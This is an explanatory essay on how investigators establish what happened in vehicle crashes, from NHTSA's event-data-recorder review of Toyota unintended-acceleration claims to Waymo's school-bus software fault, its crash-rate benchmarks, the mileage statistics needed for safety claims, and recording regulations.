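
In a typical case of unintended acceleration, a driver starts a parked car and means to hold the brake down while shifting into gear. The car shoots forward at full power and the brakes seem to have failed, sometimes for as long as 12 seconds. In the 1980s several researchers began to suspect human error. The motor-control specialist Richard Schmidt argued in 1989 that these drivers choose the correct pedal but miss it, because the muscles do not produce exactly the same movement every time.

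If so, a driver who says "I pressed the brake" is correctly reporting what she meant to do, but not what her foot did. Skilled typists made a similar mistake when they took credit for words that a program had secretly corrected. The driver's mistake is harder to recover from, because someone who thinks she is braking will press harder when the car speeds up.

In July 2003, a car drove about 750 feet through a crowd in Santa Monica, California, killing 10 people and injuring 63. Human Kinetics' *The Farmers' Market* describes the trial of the driver, Weller. Prosecution witnesses said he had looked determined, and he had wondered aloud after getting out of the car why people hadn't jumped out of his way. Schmidt testified for the defence that the facts resembled those of other pedal errors. A determined look would fit a man pressing as hard as he could on what he thought was the brake.

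Toyota drivers reported a surge of such incidents in 2009 and 2010, and many people blamed the cars' electronics. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), acquired its first device for reading Toyota's crash recorders in March 2010 and inspected 58 crashes over the next five months. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) gives the results:

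| Finding | Crashes |
|---|---|
| No usable recorder data | 6 |
| Not unintended acceleration after all | 12 |
| Floor mat trapped the accelerator | 1 |
| Pedal error the most likely cause | 39 |

In 29 of the 39 probable pedal errors, the recorder showed no braking, and in six more the driver braked only in the last second. In 35 of the 39, the driver held the accelerator down or pressed it further. NASA engineers, whom NHTSA had asked to examine the electronics, found no electronic cause of large throttle openings.

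The floor-mat case shows that pedal errors don't explain all the recent crashes, as Schmidt and a co-author had suggested in 2010 they might. The recorder data supported the driver in that case, since the brake light switch was on throughout while the accelerator stayed at one high reading. NHTSA thinks that trapped pedals also caused most of the rare, long incidents at high speed, and Toyota had already recalled over seven million cars for trapped or sticking pedals. The inspected crashes were not a random sample, because each car needed a recorder that NHTSA could read and an owner who consented. The figure of 39 out of 40 is therefore not an estimate for all complaints.

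### What a recorder stores

Event data recorders save a few measurements from the seconds around a crash. Carmakers have used them since the early 1990s, according to NHTSA. NHTSA (2011) published printouts from its inspections, including one from a 2010 Camry that hit a kerb in a car park. The driver had complained that the car suddenly accelerated after they put a foot on the brake and shifted into Drive.

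| Seconds before the trigger (approx.) | Speed | Brake | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7 mph | Off | Off |
| 4 | 2.5 mph | Off | Full |
| 3 | 12.4 mph | On | Full |
| 2 | 13.7 mph | On | Full |
| 1 | 18.6 mph | On | Full |
| 0 | 16.2 mph | On | Full |

The driver was right about having braked, but the accelerator was fully down before the brake came on, and it stayed down. In another case, the driver of a RAV4 said that both pedals were down and the car would not stop until it hit a brick wall. Its recorder had saved two sets of readings about nine seconds apart. In all twelve readings, the accelerator was fully down and the brake was off.

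These records contain only one reading a second, so they could miss a quick tap on the brake. The brake entry is only on or off, so it doesn't show how hard anyone pressed. The accelerator entry shows where the pedal was but not what held it there. The RAV4's pedal reading stayed at exactly 3.71 volts, but a pedal caught under a floor mat would also produce a constant reading. An investigator needs the brake entry and an inspection of the car's interior to tell whether a foot or a mat held the pedal down. No recorder stores what the driver was looking at or intended.

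Six of the crashes had no usable data. Five were apparently too mild to trigger the recorder. In the sixth, NHTSA believes someone replaced the recorder during $9,000 worth of repairs.

Safety Research & Strategies (2011) criticised the recorder data in the government's findings and the design of Toyota's pedal sensor. A faulty pedal sensor could in principle give both the engine and the recorder a false reading. But it would not explain why the brake light switch stayed off in 29 crashes if those drivers were pressing the brake.

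NHTSA checked the recorders by comparing their output with that of separate instruments on a test track, reading one recorder with every readout device it owned, and comparing the data from each crash with physical evidence such as damage and marks on the road. It also found that the brakes of its test cars could overcome a fully open throttle, although repeated pumping can weaken them. A driver who had pressed the brake hard from the start should therefore have been able to stop.

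Investigators can still learn from testimony what the driver was trying to do, and it gives them claims to check. Testimony and recorder data can also be hard to separate. In 2014 Robert Ruginis petitioned NHTSA to investigate Corollas, arguing that the recorder from his wife's crash supported her account that the car accelerated after she braked.

### How Waymo traced its school-bus fault

A driverless car has no driver to question, but its operator has a much fuller record. In the autumn of 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, began driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the account that Waymo had to file. Together with NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the regulator's investigation, it gives this sequence:

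| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet receives it |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on; Waymo's monitoring of the fleet picks this up |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events, identify the behaviour and write a fix |
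| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation, prompted by media reports |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix across the fleet |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |

Before the fault appeared, Waymo had already designed its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the August release, the prediction software sometimes misclassified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. The fix stopped the software from prioritising clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

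The recall report cites no explanation by any of the cars. Its statement that the driving system "reasoned that it should proceed" is the company's description of a calculation. The engineers traced a rise in the number of events to a change in the software. The report mentions "successful validation" of the fix but doesn't say whether this included replaying the encounters in simulation. A replay would have been a good test, because engineers can run the same recorded scene through the software with and without the new prediction method and see whether the car stays where it is.

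"It drove on because it had classed itself as blocking the bus" could well be a faithful reason for what happened on 22 September, even though no car ever produced that statement. If it explained all the illegal passes, the fix should have ended them. But Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA reviewed came after November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the fix. In November 2026, the regulator began examining whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The original explanation may still be correct for the earlier ones, because different faults can produce the same illegal pass.

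One later incident looks different. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the mistake was not unique to machines.

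This log contains words, and they probably affected what the car did. An engineer could test this by replaying the scene with the answer changed to "Yes". The question also shows what information the software needed, but not why it needed help with a bus that had strobing red lights and two extended stop arms. The Board had not yet determined the probable cause.

### Crash rates and their benchmarks

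Since the school-bus passes caused no collisions, they do not appear in crash statistics, which are the main evidence that driverless cars are safe. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes with those of people driving in the same places:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
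|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The figures for serious injury imply about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. They include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The improvement is smallest for front-to-rear collisions, which another driver can cause from behind. Injuries in these collisions fell by 48 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for collisions between vehicles at junctions.

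Waymo did this analysis itself, although it publishes the report numbers so that others can repeat it from government data. The human benchmark comes from police records, which leave out crashes that people don't report. Waymo corrects for this only in the "any reported injury" figure, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. Leaving the other two figures uncorrected makes human drivers look safer than they are, so underreporting gives sceptics little support.

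A stronger objection is that the benchmark averages over all drivers, including drunk, exhausted and reckless ones. Someone who would otherwise have ridden with a careful, sober driver gains less than 95 per cent. The benchmark also covers only ordinary streets, not freeways. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp-closure signs. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo later recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and others had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

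The rates also cover the whole operation, including the remote assistants, and every version of the software that drove those miles. A bad release could raise the risk for weeks before the average rose noticeably.

### How many miles a claim needs

If a fleet has no crashes of some kind, its true rate could still be above zero. Suppose the true rate is *r* crashes per mile and crashes happen independently. The chance of seeing none in *n* miles is

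P(no crashes) = e^(−rn)

This falls to 5 per cent when rn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. So after n miles without a crash, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of driving n miles without a crash would have been less than 5 per cent.

Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in three of its areas. The rule gives a different verdict on each:

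| Area | Miles | Upper bound (3/n), per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The bound is far below the human rate in Los Angeles and slightly below it in Austin. Atlanta also shows a "100 per cent" reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over that distance, so having none is weak evidence.

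Deaths need much more driving. In recent years, about 1.2 people have died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Treating each death as a separate crash, a fleet would need

n = 3 / (1.2 per 100 million miles) = 250 million miles

without a fatal crash to show that it was no worse than that. At 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, it would need about 273 million. To show that it was at least twice as safe as the 1.2 figure, it would need 500 million. A single fatal crash raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the 250 million miles become roughly 395 million. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so a fair comparison for city taxis might need a lower rate and therefore more miles.

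Waymo's 271.3 million miles are of the right order of magnitude, but its published table combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not settle the question for deaths alone. The miles also come from more than one version of the software, and each version is statistically a different driver. If each of 4,488 cars drove 200 miles a day, the fleet would need about nine months to cover 250 million miles, but the release that fixed the school-bus fault came only eleven weeks after the release that caused it. Any one version will probably be replaced before its mileage alone could prove that it kills fewer people than human drivers do.

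### Safety cases and recording rules

A new release has no mileage of its own, so a company has to argue for its safety without it. One way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The main claim might be that a robotaxi is safe to operate in Austin. Engineers break this into smaller claims, such as that the car detects school buses and that it stays stopped for them. They support each claim with evidence such as simulations, track tests and results from the road. They also have to state their assumptions, such as that remote assistants answer correctly.

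Waymo says it judges whether its cars are ready by the methods in its safety case and uses crash rates as a check afterwards. The school-bus fault shows how a safety case can fail. Waymo changed how its software predicted other road users, which impaired a behaviour that depended on those predictions, so evidence gathered before August about stopping for buses no longer applied. Developers must therefore identify which claims in a safety case each change could affect. The proof for a simple backup controller, by contrast, still holds when the controller it supervises is changed.

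Governments regulate some of the data used in these arguments. In 2011 the U.S. Department of Transportation said NHTSA was considering a rule to require event data recorders in all passenger vehicles. Federal law still lets manufacturers choose whether to fit one, but it specifies what any recorder they fit must store, including speed, accelerator position and whether the brake was on. An amendment adopted in 2024 extends the record before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raises the recording rate from two readings a second to ten.

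Operators of driverless cars must also report crashes to NHTSA under a standing order. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one such report, from Miami Beach in July 2026. In Waymo's account, its car had stopped when another car made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, throwing the bicycle into the front of the Waymo. The narrative covers where everyone was and what they did, but not what the software computed. Like a driver's testimony, it comes from one of the parties, although the company has recordings to base it on.

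The European Union has required event data recorders in all new cars since July 2024. UN Regulation 157 also requires cars that can steer themselves along a motorway to log the times of events, such as when the system was on, when it began an emergency manoeuvre and when it asked the driver to take over. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to document their safety concept, manage safety throughout the vehicle's life and report serious incidents. The UN's wider regulation on automated driving, which had a complete text by early 2026, makes the safety case a central requirement.

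None of these rules requires a car to give its reason for an individual manoeuvre. Regulation 157 comes closest, since it requires the log to include a broad cause for each request that the driver take over, such as a planned event or a system failure. That explains why the system asked the driver to take over, but not why it had changed lanes a minute earlier. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but only for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, not for the movements of a car.

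If a car writes reasons as it drives, investigators could demand the text along with the other logs, but they would have to test it like any other testimony.

### What someone who was hit can learn

A person hit by a driverless car may object that fleet statistics don't settle her claim. Even if the fleet injures far fewer people than human drivers would, it may still be true that this car should have avoided her. A court deciding the claim needs an account of that collision.

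On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the crash using footage from the Waymo's cameras and a school surveillance camera. The girl got out of a queued car, passed in front of it and behind a large SUV, and ran across the road. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. It braked, hit her with the front right of the car, and stopped almost immediately. She reported minor injuries.

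Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This is a counterfactual replay, which keeps the scene the same and substitutes a different driver. Her family can learn from it, as they could not from a crash rate, that once she had run out, this car probably responded better than a person would have.

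But the answer depends on where the replay begins. One of Waymo's established models of an attentive driver starts with the automated car's speed and position at the moment the conflict begins, so it tests only how well a driver responds, not whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly. The regulator is interested in that earlier stage. NHTSA (2026) noted the other children, the crossing guard and the double-parked vehicles, and EVMagz (2026) reports that the agency opened its investigation to assess whether the car had shown appropriate caution.

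A rough calculation shows how much the starting speed matters. Under steady braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. The car's braking took it from 17 mph to about 6 before it reached the child. The same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car completely from

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph

A car going 15 mph would therefore have stopped just short of her if she had run out at the same distance ahead. The crash happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph zone. Waymo's car was obeying the limit, but it might not have hit her if it had been going a few miles an hour slower. Both counterfactuals can be correct, because one compares the car with a human driver who starts at the same speed and the other with the same car going slightly slower.

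Waymo (2026) has since introduced a model meant to represent a careful, competent driver avoiding a collision. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents the research behind it, and four of the paper's seven authors work for Waymo. The model may still be right, but a court would want someone independent to test it, particularly since different assumptions about the human driver could change the predicted speed at impact.

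With the logs and the exact version of the software, an expert could also test whether the car had taken the school into account. She could replay the approach with the queue, the crossing guard and the other children removed. If the car still chose 17 mph, they had not affected its speed. If it chose 25, something she removed had made it slow down, and she could restore the items one at a time to find out which. This would give the family a faithful reason, or show that a plausible one was false, without requiring the car to explain itself.

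Once the car in a replay behaves differently from the real one, the recording no longer shows what everyone else would have done, so the expert has to make assumptions. The child might have stopped, for example, if a slower car had given her time to see it. The company also holds most of the evidence, including the software and the simulator. The school's camera gave the NTSB one source outside Waymo's control, but it could not show what the software had detected. A claimant who cannot get the logs has to rely on the company's summary of them.

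Even if a perfect replay showed that the car did not respond to the crossing guard, someone would still have to judge whether 17 mph was too fast and whether a careful driver would have slowed down. Unlike the car, the people who set its speed near schools can be questioned in court about what they considered and why they thought it was enough.
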